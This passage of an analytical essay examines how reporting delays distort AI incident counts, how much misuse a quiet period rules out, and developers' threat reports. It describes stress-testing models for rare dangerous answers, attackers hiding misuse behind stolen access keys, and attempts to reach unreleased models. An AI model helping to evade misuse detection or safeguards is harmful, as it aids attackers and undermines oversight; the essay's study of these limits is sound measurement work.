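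Those 26 incidents can't explain the whole fall. Even if all of them happened in the second half of 2023, the count for that half would rise from 36 to 62, still well below the first half's 87. Truncation could explain the entire difference only if at most 41% of the second half's incidents had reached the database by mid-January, and on this calculation at least 58% had. The fourth quarter should also have been the least complete, yet it had more incidents than the third. More cases have arrived since, including four from September to December 2023 in Atherton's list of 108, but the second half would need 25 beyond the 62 to match the first.

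The number of recorded incidents therefore probably did fall during 2023, but this is weak evidence that companies had started to prevent them. Surfshark inferred prevention from the counts alone. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found a large increase in 2023 in reports related to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. If journalists covered strange chatbot behavior heavily in the first few months and then lost interest, the count would fall even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

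It is harder to say how many of the 26 were late news and how many reflect changes at the database. Some were probably public knowledge when Surfshark did its count, because the AIID had a backlog. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that the editors had processed much of it by around November 2024. Of the 58 incidents they added in the following two months, seven happened before 2024, two of them in the last quarter of 2023. Atherton (2024), in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, noted that some of the 46 incidents added in August and September 2024 were a few years old.

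An analyst could settle this by comparing a copy of the database from January 2024 with one from early 2025. Some incidents from 2023 will appear only in the later copy. If the first report of such an incident was published after 16 January 2024, the news was late; otherwise, the database was late to add it. Incidents that editors merged or that have different dates in the two copies reflect editorial changes. The comparison would also give a revised count for each quarter, which the AI Index's yearly totals do not provide.

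### Comparing years at the same age

The increase to 233 in 2024 is 89% if the 2023 count is 123, but 56% if it is 149. Reuel's 56.4% compares a new count for 2024 with a 2023 count that had an extra year to grow. This understates the increase if the 2024 count also grows.

The following year, Stanford HAI instead compared 362 incidents in 2025 with the original count of 233 for 2024, an increase of 55%. The last column below shows the effect of using a revised count for the earlier year. The revised 2024 count is an estimate, based on the assumption that it grew by 21% within a year, as the 2023 count did.

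| Year | First count in the AI Index | Increase over the previous year's first count | Increase over the previous year's revised count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 233 | 89% | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 55% | 28% (assumed revision) |

Growth in incidents slowed in 2025 according to both columns. Growth looks steady across the two editions, at 56% and then 55%, only because the method changed and the two figures come from different columns.

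The 2024 count of 233 was also out of date by the time of the comparison. Seven of the 108 incidents that the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026 happened in 2024. Unless the editors removed or redated others, the 2024 count must have been at least 240, so the increase in 2025 was at most 51%.

Counts should be compared at the same age, so that each year has had equally long for late reports to arrive. This is like comparing software flaws after the same number of days, and is a reason to prefer the 89% to the 56%. But equal ages are not enough if the editors have become faster. Suppose 200 incidents happen every year, and a few weeks after the end of each year the database has half of the first year's incidents but 80% of the second year's. The count rises by 60%, from 100 to 160, although the number of incidents has not changed.

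The AIID's editors cleared much of their backlog in late 2024, so the first count for 2024 was probably more complete than the first count for 2023. The 89% is therefore probably too high and the 56% too low. The increase in incidents that eventually reach the database may well lie between them.

### Estimating the incidents still to come

An analyst who can't wait a year can use nowcasting. Suppose a database has recorded 40 incidents for the quarter that ended two weeks ago. The analyst looks up how many incidents the database had recorded for earlier quarters two weeks after they ended, and how many it had a year later. The numbers in this table are invented.

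| Quarter | Recorded after two weeks | Recorded after a year | Share recorded after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 50 | 48% |
| Second | 30 | 58 | 52% |
| Third | 33 | 66 | 50% |
| Latest | 40 | not yet known; estimate 80 | 50% (assumed) |

The three earlier quarters had 87 incidents after two weeks and 174 after a year, so the early counts were half complete. If the latest quarter is also half complete, its 40 incidents suggest a final count of about 80. In general, if n is the number recorded so far and F(a) is the share usually recorded by age a, the estimate is

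N = n / F(a)

If the analyst skipped the correction and compared 40 with the third quarter's 66, they would report a fall of 39% instead of a rise of 21%.

The estimate of 80 incidents is uncertain for two reasons. Even if each incident has exactly a 50% chance of being in the database after two weeks, random variation means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60 to 100. The share of incidents recorded within two weeks could also have changed. If it is now 40%, the estimate should be 100, and if it is 60%, the estimate should be 67.

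The result is also only an estimate of what the database will contain after a year, so it leaves out incidents that take longer to surface and harms that are never recorded as incidents. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton describes all the reporting worldwide as a fraction of what people experience. Booth also reports that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, is working with the AIID on ways to interpret its data using methods from disease surveillance, where nowcasting became widespread during the COVID-19 pandemic.

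### Delays measured from weekly snapshots

*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) measures how late events enter the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), a database of wars and protests. Like the AIID, ACLED relies on human coders, and it publishes an update every week. The researchers downloaded the data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and compared each download with the previous one to find African events that had not appeared before. An event's delay was the number of weeks between its date and its first appearance in the data.

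Measuring the delays required repeated downloads because ACLED's own timestamp changes whenever somebody edits a record, so it doesn't show when the event first entered the database. For the week that began on 17 June 2024, the download of 30 June, a week after that week ended, contained 445 events, about half of the 870 in a download from December.

Razakason and colleagues then estimated the hazard rate for entering the database in each week after an event. If this rate is π₁ for the first week, π₂ for the second and so on, the share of events recorded by week t is

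F(t) = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₜ)

For example, if 30% of events enter the database in the first week and 20% of the remainder in the second, it contains 44% of them after two weeks (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), which is the share needed for a nowcast.

More than half of the events entered ACLED within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and 90% within 100. The long delays were largely due to "bulk uploads", in which ACLED added many old events for one country on the same day. Razakason and colleagues excluded these uploads and followed delays only up to 20 weeks, because a nowcast should not treat occasional batches of old events as normal reporting.

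Delays were also generally shorter for events with more deaths and for events in democracies. In Sudan, many events entered within the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the chance of entering was highest around week 13. An analyst who applied one average share to both countries would therefore correct Sudan's recent counts too much and Cameroon's too little.

The same problem could affect trends in different kinds of AI harm. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination declined in 2025, while incidents of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. A scam can become public as soon as its victim talks to a journalist, but discrimination by an algorithm may come to light only through an audit or a lawsuit. If discrimination cases typically take longer to reach the databases, that delay could explain some of their decline in 2025. An analyst would have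 to estimate F(a) separately for each kind of harm before concluding that any kind had become less common.

Much of the data for such a study of the AIID already exists, because the project has offered weekly snapshots since March 2021. Three additions would make the study easier and more reliable:

- a date of first entry on every record that never changes afterwards
- a log of merged records and altered incident dates
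- a label on old incidents that editors found in a special search, so that analysts can treat them as ACLED's bulk uploads

Atherton and McGregor's guide currently treats a note about a long gap between an incident and its entry as optional. The OECD would need to publish dated copies of its monitor's monthly counts for outsiders to see how much they change.

Anyone who repeats the ACLED study with AI incidents also has to avoid right truncation in the delays. The simplest way is to choose a maximum delay, such as one year, and leave out incidents that happened less than a year before the last snapshot.

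### When past delays are a bad guide

Nowcasting assumes that incidents reach the database as quickly as they used to. The AIID's recent history shows that this assumption can fail badly. insideHPC's *Study* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Surfshark counted 91 incidents for 2022. Reuel's 2024 chapter implies that the count had grown only to 93 by the following year. Someone who relied on this pattern in January 2024 would have expected a small revision to the 2023 count as well, but it grew by 26. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2022 count was already several months old in May 2023 and had less room to grow. But the AIID was also recording fewer incidents in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to limited data collection rather than a real decline. A year in which editors add little is a poor basis for predicting how much they will add once they have more time.

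When only a few people maintain a database, one person's absence can distort its recent incident counts. At one point, a single person had compiled about half of the AIID's reports. If that person took three months off, the latest quarters would appear to have few incidents, and a nowcast based on normal delays would correct for only part of the gap. When the person returned and worked through the backlog, the same nowcast would overestimate the number of new incidents.

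Editors can also find older incidents by searching new sources. In early 2026, an editor searched news sources from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for incidents the database had missed, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Such searches improve the record but raise the counts for the years in which the incidents happened. The additions don't show whether harm in the region is increasing, and later years would not get similar additions unless the editors kept searching there.

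A change in media attention is harder to correct for, because it affects which incidents journalists write about at all. Atherton told Booth that the rise in AI incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. If journalists cover one in ten AI scams one year and two in ten the next, the final count doubles even if the number of scams stays the same. Estimating the number of late reports cannot reveal this. An analyst would need a source that does not depend on the press, such as fraud claims at banks or a regular survey of victims.

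If the share recorded early has been changing, the analyst should at least base F(a) on the most recent periods old enough to judge, and publish the estimate as a range. A sudden change in how many records editors add per week may mean that even the recent share no longer applies.

### Forecasts based on incomplete counts

These gaps can carry over into forecasts of incident counts. One team forecast the AIID's yearly totals up to 2030 using a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a change in the growth rate around 2021. Its median forecast rose from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, when the 90% range was about 1,250 to 2,500.

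The team estimated the total for 2025 by scaling up the number of incidents recorded so far, using the share of a year's incidents that had usually happened by the same month. This accounts for the months still to come, but assumes the database already has every incident from the months that have passed. Suppose 200 incidents happen in a year, half of them by the end of June, and the database has 70 of those 100 in early July. Doubling the 70 gives a forecast of 140, which is 60 too low. The team acknowledged that late entries make its figure for the current year too low, and proposed to measure the delays from the AIID's weekly snapshots.

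Late entries also make the forecasting method look more accurate than it would have been at the time. To test the method, the team retrospectively forecast 2024 using only the counts up to 2023. The model predicted 204 incidents, close to the 215 in the team's dataset. But it used the revised 2023 count of 149, whereas a forecaster in January 2024 would have seen about 123. With the lower figure, the model would probably have predicted fewer incidents and missed by more. A fair test would use the counts as they stood on the date of each simulated forecast, which the old snapshots make possible.

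The team described its result as a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030, measured from the 215 incidents in its dataset for 2024. Measured from the team's own median forecast for 2025, the same 2030 range is only a 4- to 8-fold increase. If the count for the starting year is incomplete, any later rise looks steeper.

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was well below the 362 in the AI Index. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team's dataset also had fewer incidents for 2024 than the Index did. But late entries can only widen the gap, unless the editors remove or merge many records.

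### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced AI models, now limit how long developers can wait before reporting an incident to the authorities, but Booth notes that this requirement covers only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Most of the scams and deepfakes in the AIID would not qualify.

Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, not from when it happens. Article 73 of the AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk AI system at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten days if somebody has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

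SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days.

Suppose a developer must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and it discovers in March 2027 that its model caused one in November 2026. It can report the incident two weeks later and meet the deadline, although four months have passed since the harm. If it never discovers the incident, the deadline never applies. The report also goes to an authority, not a public database, so a judge who relies on the AIID may still have to wait for a journalist to find out about the incident.

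## Claims that a released AI model has not been misused

A developer that discovers no incident may tell the public that nobody seems to have misused its model. OpenAI made an early statement of this kind about GPT-2, a language model it released in four sizes during 2019. It published the smallest in February and held back the others because it was worried about misuse. When it released the largest in November, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

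OpenAI had nine months of experience with GPT-2 by then, but only the smallest version had been public for that long. The second version came out in May and the third in August. The largest had not been public, so there was no record of how outsiders would use it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases were meant to give time to study the risks. In August, OpenAI had written that malicious use of the third version could change its plan to release the largest one, which left about eleven weeks to look for such use.

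OpenAI also had a limited view of how people used the model, because anyone could download the released versions and run them privately, leaving OpenAI no record. The company watched public forums and found talk of misuse but no direct misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats and that well-resourced groups, such as state-backed hackers, are harder to observe. Its own software detected about 95% of the text written by the largest version, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on alone.

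### One model or a whole class

OpenAI's statement covered only GPT-2 and what the company had seen by November 2019, so the later misuse of much stronger language models by criminals and governments doesn't count against it. Proof that a spammer had used GPT-2 that summer would refute the broader claim that nobody had misused the model, but not OpenAI's statement, because the misuse could have happened without OpenAI seeing strong evidence of it.

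In the same passage, OpenAI predicted that misuse of text generators in general would become more likely as their output became "more reliable and coherent". Later misuse supports this prediction and counts against anyone who concluded from GPT-2's quiet nine months that language models in general were harmless.

Whether a claim covers one model or all models matters more now that attackers combine them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that appeared to use several. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to help edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used AI models running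 on its own computers. The claim "nobody used ChatGPT to plan this campaign" could therefore be true even if someone used another language model to plan it. Without the status reports, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as a harm prevented.

### Evidence of capability and evidence of use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about malicious use into three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether a system can do the harmful task at all. The second is performance, or how well, reliably and cheaply it does the task compared with other tools. The third is observed use, or whether people use it for that purpose.

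OpenAI had evidence at all three stages for GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was plausible. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the third version and 6.07 for the second, so the largest version performed only slightly better than the third, which was already available. The statement about misuse belongs to the third stage and is compatible with the propaganda experiment, because a model can be capable of something that nobody has yet used it for.

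Observed use is direct evidence, and it can correct wrong guesses about what attackers want. Goldstein and Sastry note that US analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was that criminals used encryption to hide from the police. A developer could make a similar mistake by searching its records for terrorists who ask how to make a chemical weapon, when the terrorists are using the model to plan the timing and location of an attack. A claim of no misuse is therefore weak evidence unless the developer says what kinds of misuse it looked for.

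Goldstein and Sastry also warn that many malicious uses probably go undetected, and that undetected cases may differ from the detected ones. Observed use of one system does not necessarily predict how later ones will be used, because attackers may adopt a new model after ignoring its predecessors.

Capability tests can also fail to detect a real effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments that measure how much AI help improves people's performance on a harmful task or a safe stand-in for one. A small experiment may find no significant difference even if the AI makes people several times more capable. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers who call a model safe to show that any effect falls within limits set in advance. A developer who makes a claim about misuse can meet the same standard by stating how much misuse its evidence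 rules out.

### How much misuse a quiet period rules out

Suppose misuse of a certain kind happens at a constant rate of r events a year. The chance of no events in n years is exp(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, we set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers have discussed since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If nobody misuses a model in six months, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misuse is 3/0.5, or six events a year. At any higher rate, six months without misuse would have had less than a 5% chance.

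The rule also works for separate cases, such as patients or documents. The exact limit after N cases without an event is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N when N is large. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this to software that flags AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that such software wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 human-written documents, an auditor must test 2,995 of them without a false alarm. The documents must be independent, and several by the same author may not be. Similarly, a thousand accounts with no observed misuse provide much less evidence if they all belong to one company than if they belong to unrelated customers.

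After six months without an event, we can't confidently rule out a rate of five events a year, but the true rate could be zero. The limit of six a year is therefore not an estimate of the true rate.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two things whenever a study reports no side effects. The first is how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and the second is how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three covers the second question. For AI misuse, the thoroughness of detection can matter much more.

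### Misuse that comes to light late or never

So far, we have assumed that the developer notices misuse immediately. Suppose instead that the developer notices half of all cases within nine months of the misuse, and that the lags follow an exponential distribution. The mean lag μ is then 9/ln(2), or about 13 months.

If an event happened u months before the data cut-off, the chance that the developer has noticed it by then is 1 − exp(−u/μ). An event from six months ago has a 37% chance and one from last month only about 7%. Effective exposure is the part of the observation period in which an event would have had time to be noticed, and we get it by adding up these chances over the T months of observation:

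E = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − exp(−u/μ)) du = T − μ(1 − exp(−T/μ))

For six months, this comes to 6 − 13 × 0.37, or about 1.2 months. That is a tenth of a year, so the upper limit rises from six events a year to about 30.

Some misuse never comes to light. If d is the share of misuse that the developer would eventually notice, the limit becomes 3/(dE), with E in years. The last column below is based on the assumptions that d is one half and that the nine-month median applies to the cases that are noticed.

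| Months without a known event | Effective exposure in months | Upper limit per year, no lag | Upper limit per year, nine-month median lag | Same lag, half never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 12 | 112 | 224 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 3 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 24 | 13.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 36 | 23.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Waiting longer reduces the effect of late detection but not the effect of misuse that stays hidden. However long the developer waits, the lag removes at most μ, or 13 months, of exposure, so after three years the limit is only about 50% higher than it would be without a lag. The undetected half doubles the limit in every row and would still do so after 20 years.

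If the same lag applied to GPT-2, the eleven weeks after the third version's release would have amounted to about one week of effective exposure. The real lag for GPT-2 is unknown, and because OpenAI could not see private use, it may only ever have noticed a small share of any misuse.

These results depend on how the lags are distributed, as well as on their median. If every case took exactly nine months to notice, six months with no noticed cases would provide no evidence about misuse. If the developer noticed half of all cases immediately and the other half only after two years, six months would count as three months of exposure, and the limit would be 12 cases a year. Growth also matters, because it makes more of the cases recent. If a model's use and misuse grow steadily from zero over the six months, the effective exposure falls from 1.2 months to about 0.8.

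The share that comes to light is harder to find out than the lag, because a developer can't count the cases it has missed. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report that they have had no burglary with one where only 10% do. In both cities, nobody reports a burglary, but only in the first can we be fairly sure that burglaries are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which found that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's databases. A d of 0.91 would raise an upper limit by only about a tenth. Misuse of a model is probably harder to detect, though, because bird strikes leave marks on the plane, while people who misuse a model may try to hide it.

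A claim of "no evidence of misuse" would therefore be more useful if the developer also stated which kinds of misuse it looked for, the dates between which it looked, and its best estimates of the lag and of the share of misuse it would catch. Readers could then work out the limit themselves or dispute the estimates.

### Counting queries instead of months

A month in which a thousand people use a model is a weaker test than a month in which a hundred million do. Exposure can also be counted in queries, the requests users send to a model, and a test with few queries can rule out little. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 900 test queries, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers at one in 300. At that rate, 90,000 similar queries would produce 300 dangerous answers.

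In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information out of each test query. A model's answers vary, so a query it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Two queries that both failed to produce a dangerous answer can therefore have very different elicitation probabilities, perhaps one in 100 and one in a billion.

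Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. More queries mean a higher maximum, and Jones and colleagues found that this maximum grows in a regular way. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

log(1/n) ≈ aQ + b

They fit the constants a and b to those ten scores and extend the line to a much larger n. This forecasts the score of the most dangerous query among, say, 90,000.

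To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from a few of them, and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is much better than the rule of three can do, but the range is still wide, because a forecast of one in 10,000 with that margin could mean a true value anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Underestimating the risk is the worse error in a safety test, and across all the test sizes the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

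Small chances also add up over many queries. If 10,000 people each send a query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer.

This kind of test has no reporting lag, because the tester sees the answer at once. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could run it on live traffic to forecast how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk. But the forecast covers what the model writes, not what people do with it, so in Goldstein and Sastry's terms it is evidence of capability. Most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and someone who receives that sentence may already know what it says, may never have meant to act on it, or may fail to do so.

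The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and Jones and colleagues leave this effect to later work. Their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while popular models handle billions a day. The extrapolation may hold at that scale, but they had no data to check it.

### Gaps in developers' own misuse reports

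When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can search the records for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through its detection software, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the users were doing and, if they can, who they are. Anthropic bans the accounts after that, and publishes later.

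Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A case disrupted at the start of that period was therefore published about nine months later, and one disrupted at the end as little as ten days later. For some cases, the report also gives a date for the activity itself.

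| Operation | Dated activity | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 | 12 months |
| Articles for Russian state media about Moldova | false claims before the election of 28 September 2025 | more than 11 months |
| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | fake news site registered on 10 May 2026 | 4 months |
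| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | coordinated posts on 4 June 2026 | 3 months |

In June and July 2025, the operator of the fake news sites set up most of the accounts that promoted them. Anthropic dates the first signs of coordination to 11 September but does not make clear whether it noticed them that day or later. It removed the operator's account in December at the earliest, at least eleven weeks after the articles appeared.

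We can't use these gaps to estimate the usual lag, because they leave out every operation that Anthropic had not found by August 2026 (right truncation). Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. The nine-month median in the calculation above is therefore an assumption.

The delay before misuse is detected affects what a developer can honestly say about its own model, and outside judges face a further delay until the developer decides to publish. Anthropic's previous threat report had come out in November 2025, so someone who relied on these reports would have learned of no new cases for ten months and then of many on one day, even though the misuse itself did not follow that pattern.

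The reports also contain evidence of misuse that the developers could have missed. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations it describes after outside tips, one from a group that tracks Russian mercenaries and one from OpenAI. Such tips could help estimate the share of misuse that a developer catches. If outsiders found ten operations on their own, and the developer's systems had already flagged six of them, that would suggest the systems catch about 60%. The true share is probably lower, because careless operations are easy for both to find. Anthropic would have to publish how many tips were about operations it already knew of for anyone else to make this estimate.

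Misuse is harder to detect when it runs on stolen access keys, because a developer looking for suspicious customers may see only a legitimate one. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties ran the whole campaign on other customers' stolen keys and mixed the traffic with those customers' own.

Even when a developer detects misuse, it can't tell from that alone how much harm was done. Anthropic can't see what happens to an influence operation's content once it leaves the platform. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their figures. Victims' reports to banks or the police would be better evidence but would take longer to arrive. Public incident counts are also delayed.

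### An early verdict on Claude Mythos

Anthropic's report contains a more recent statement similar to the one about GPT-2. Only one of the cases involved Claude Fable or the closely related Mythos models, which are more capable than the Claude models the attackers used. That case was distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

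Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, less than three months before the end of the period covered. With no lag, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 13 hacking operations a year. With a nine-month median lag, those twelve weeks amount to about eight days of effective exposure, and the limit rises to about 134 a year. A shorter lag is more plausible because Anthropic can search its own records, and a median of one month would give a limit of about 24 a year. The company's whole report describes only a handful of hacking groups in detail, so this quiet period is weak evidence that attackers will leave the new models alone.

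Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what these models can do for hackers. The period without reported misuse therefore tests the models with their safeguards in place, and it doesn't show what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards or obtained the weights.

The first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, had even less exposure to attackers. Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so a lack of misuse could simply mean that attackers had no access. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

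In June 2026, about two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence on the danger. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Two months was long enough for the first finding, because testing whether a model can exploit a known flaw takes only days. Evidence about whether a model can find new flaws can take longer to become public, because researchers usually delay disclosing them. "Unclear" was therefore a sensible verdict in June, and it would have been premature to read it as "no gain". Neither finding could show how much harm attackers would do with the model, since they didn't have it.

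The seven months also suggest when to look again. If the trend continued, other models would reach the same level in about November 2026. Until then, no one could observe what attackers do when that level of ability is widely available.

### Withdrawn models and weights that stay in use

Developers often replace a model within months, which limits both how much people can misuse that model and how much anyone can learn from its record. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large experiment with human participants can take months, while models change from week to week. By the time the results are ready, few people may still be using the model that was tested.

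When a developer withdraws a model that it runs itself, the window for misuse closes, but late discoveries can still come in. The developer should therefore keep looking. If a model was available for T months and the data cut-off comes w months after its withdrawal, the effective exposure is

E = T − μ(exp(−w/μ) − exp(−(T + w)/μ))

If a model was available for four months and the median lag is again nine months, its effective exposure on the day of its withdrawal is less than 0.6 months, and the upper limit is 64 events a year. A year later, the exposure has risen to 2.6 months and the limit has fallen to about 14, although nobody has used the model in the meantime. The lower limit is valid only if the developer keeps the records and somebody has a reason to search them.

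Another option is to pool the models. Three successive models with four months each give a year of exposure, but only if misuse is equally likely with each of them. This assumes that the newest model is no more useful to attackers than the oldest, which is usually what is in dispute. Pooling works better for a claim about the past, such as "customers rarely misused our models last year", than for a claim about the next release.

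Anyone with a copy of a model's downloadable weights, the files used to run it, can keep using them. The developer can't withdraw them and has no record of the queries. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that investigators look for misuse of such models in criminal forums, leaked chats and interviews with the people involved. Much of the misuse won't appear in these sources. OpenAI learned about the locally run models in the Chinese campaign only because one of the people involved also used ChatGPT.

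New evidence can always emerge about a claim that a model with downloadable weights has not been misused. Users can train an old model further or connect it to better tools, so one that was of little use to attackers in its first year can become useful in its third. A claim that covers only the first year can be judged with a cut-off some years later. An open-ended claim that nobody will misuse the model can never be confirmed, because later misuse could still refute it.

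### What drug safety can and cannot teach

Regulators face a similar problem with new drugs. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for its rate. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer the side effect without contradicting the trial.

Many drug safety problems appear only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new warnings of the most serious kind and public safety announcements. At least one of these affected 71 drugs (32%), and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. A quarter of those first events came within 2.5 years of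 approval, so a judge who stopped at that point would have found a problem with only about 8% of the drugs.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance tells drug companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. If the side effect never occurred in the trials, companies instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on how common it is. This can exaggerate the risk. After trials with 300 patients, the limit is one in 100, even if the true figure is one in 100,000. An AI developer that published upper limits for misuse would have the same problem, and a high limit after a short test could look like an admission that misuse is common.

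Reporting is also better organised for drugs than for AI models. Wei and Heim describe MedWatch, the US system for drugs, as one main system with separate forms for different groups. A patient who falls ill usually tells a doctor, who can ask which drugs the patient takes. But someone who receives a fraudulent message may never find out that a model wrote it, or which model it was.

The 4.2-year figure for drugs doesn't apply to AI. Many of the delays in drug safety come from rare reactions and slow diseases, while misuse depends on people who look for weaknesses and share what they find, so the first serious misuse of a model could come much sooner. The larger difference is that a drug's formula stays the same, so evidence from its fifth year on the market still applies to what patients take in its sixth. Five years after a language model's release, most of its users will have moved to successors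 that the original test didn't cover.

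## Social harms that build up over years

Many of the harms that people fear from AI, such as a gradual loss of trust in phone calls from banks, have no specific date, unlike frauds and cyberattacks. Suppose a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year lets AI do some of the junior work, and hires nine next year and eight the year after. Nobody loses a job, so the harm can't be tied to a particular day, and the graduates who would have been hired will never know it. A slow decline in children's reading would be just as hard to date.

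### Why a deadline suits a fraud better than a decline

A question writer can still force a gradual change into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will AI have lowered 15-year-olds' reading scores by at least 0.1 standard deviations by the end of 2030?" The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and a drop of 0.1 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. A drop of 0.09 would count as "no" and a drop of 0.11 as "yes", although the two are practically the same.

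Researchers also can't observe the drop directly. They have to estimate it by comparing students who used AI with students who didn't, and every estimate has a margin of error. If the true drop is exactly 0.1, the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it, so chance decides the verdict. It would be better to ask forecasters to predict the size of the effect at several dates, and to compare their predictions with the estimates.

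Waiting also makes it harder to find people who don't use AI to compare with those who do. If the harm grows with use, the early years are the least informative, but non-users become rarer and less typical as the technology spreads. By the time the harm is large, there may be hardly any left.

Harms without a date also tend to be missing from incident databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AIID's records by type of risk and shows at most three "socioeconomic and environmental" incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. The AIID recorded 362 incidents of all types for 2025.

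The low count shows that editors rarely find a specific event in which AI did this kind of damage, but the damage could still be large, because the AIID accepts only specific events. If AI reduced the pay of a million translators by 2% a year, the total loss would be very large, yet the database might not gain a single record. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that voluntary reporting makes the data a biased sample, but even perfect reporting would miss harm that can't be traced to specific events.

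### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. An earlier prediction was of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, so these forecasts had many opportunities to come true.

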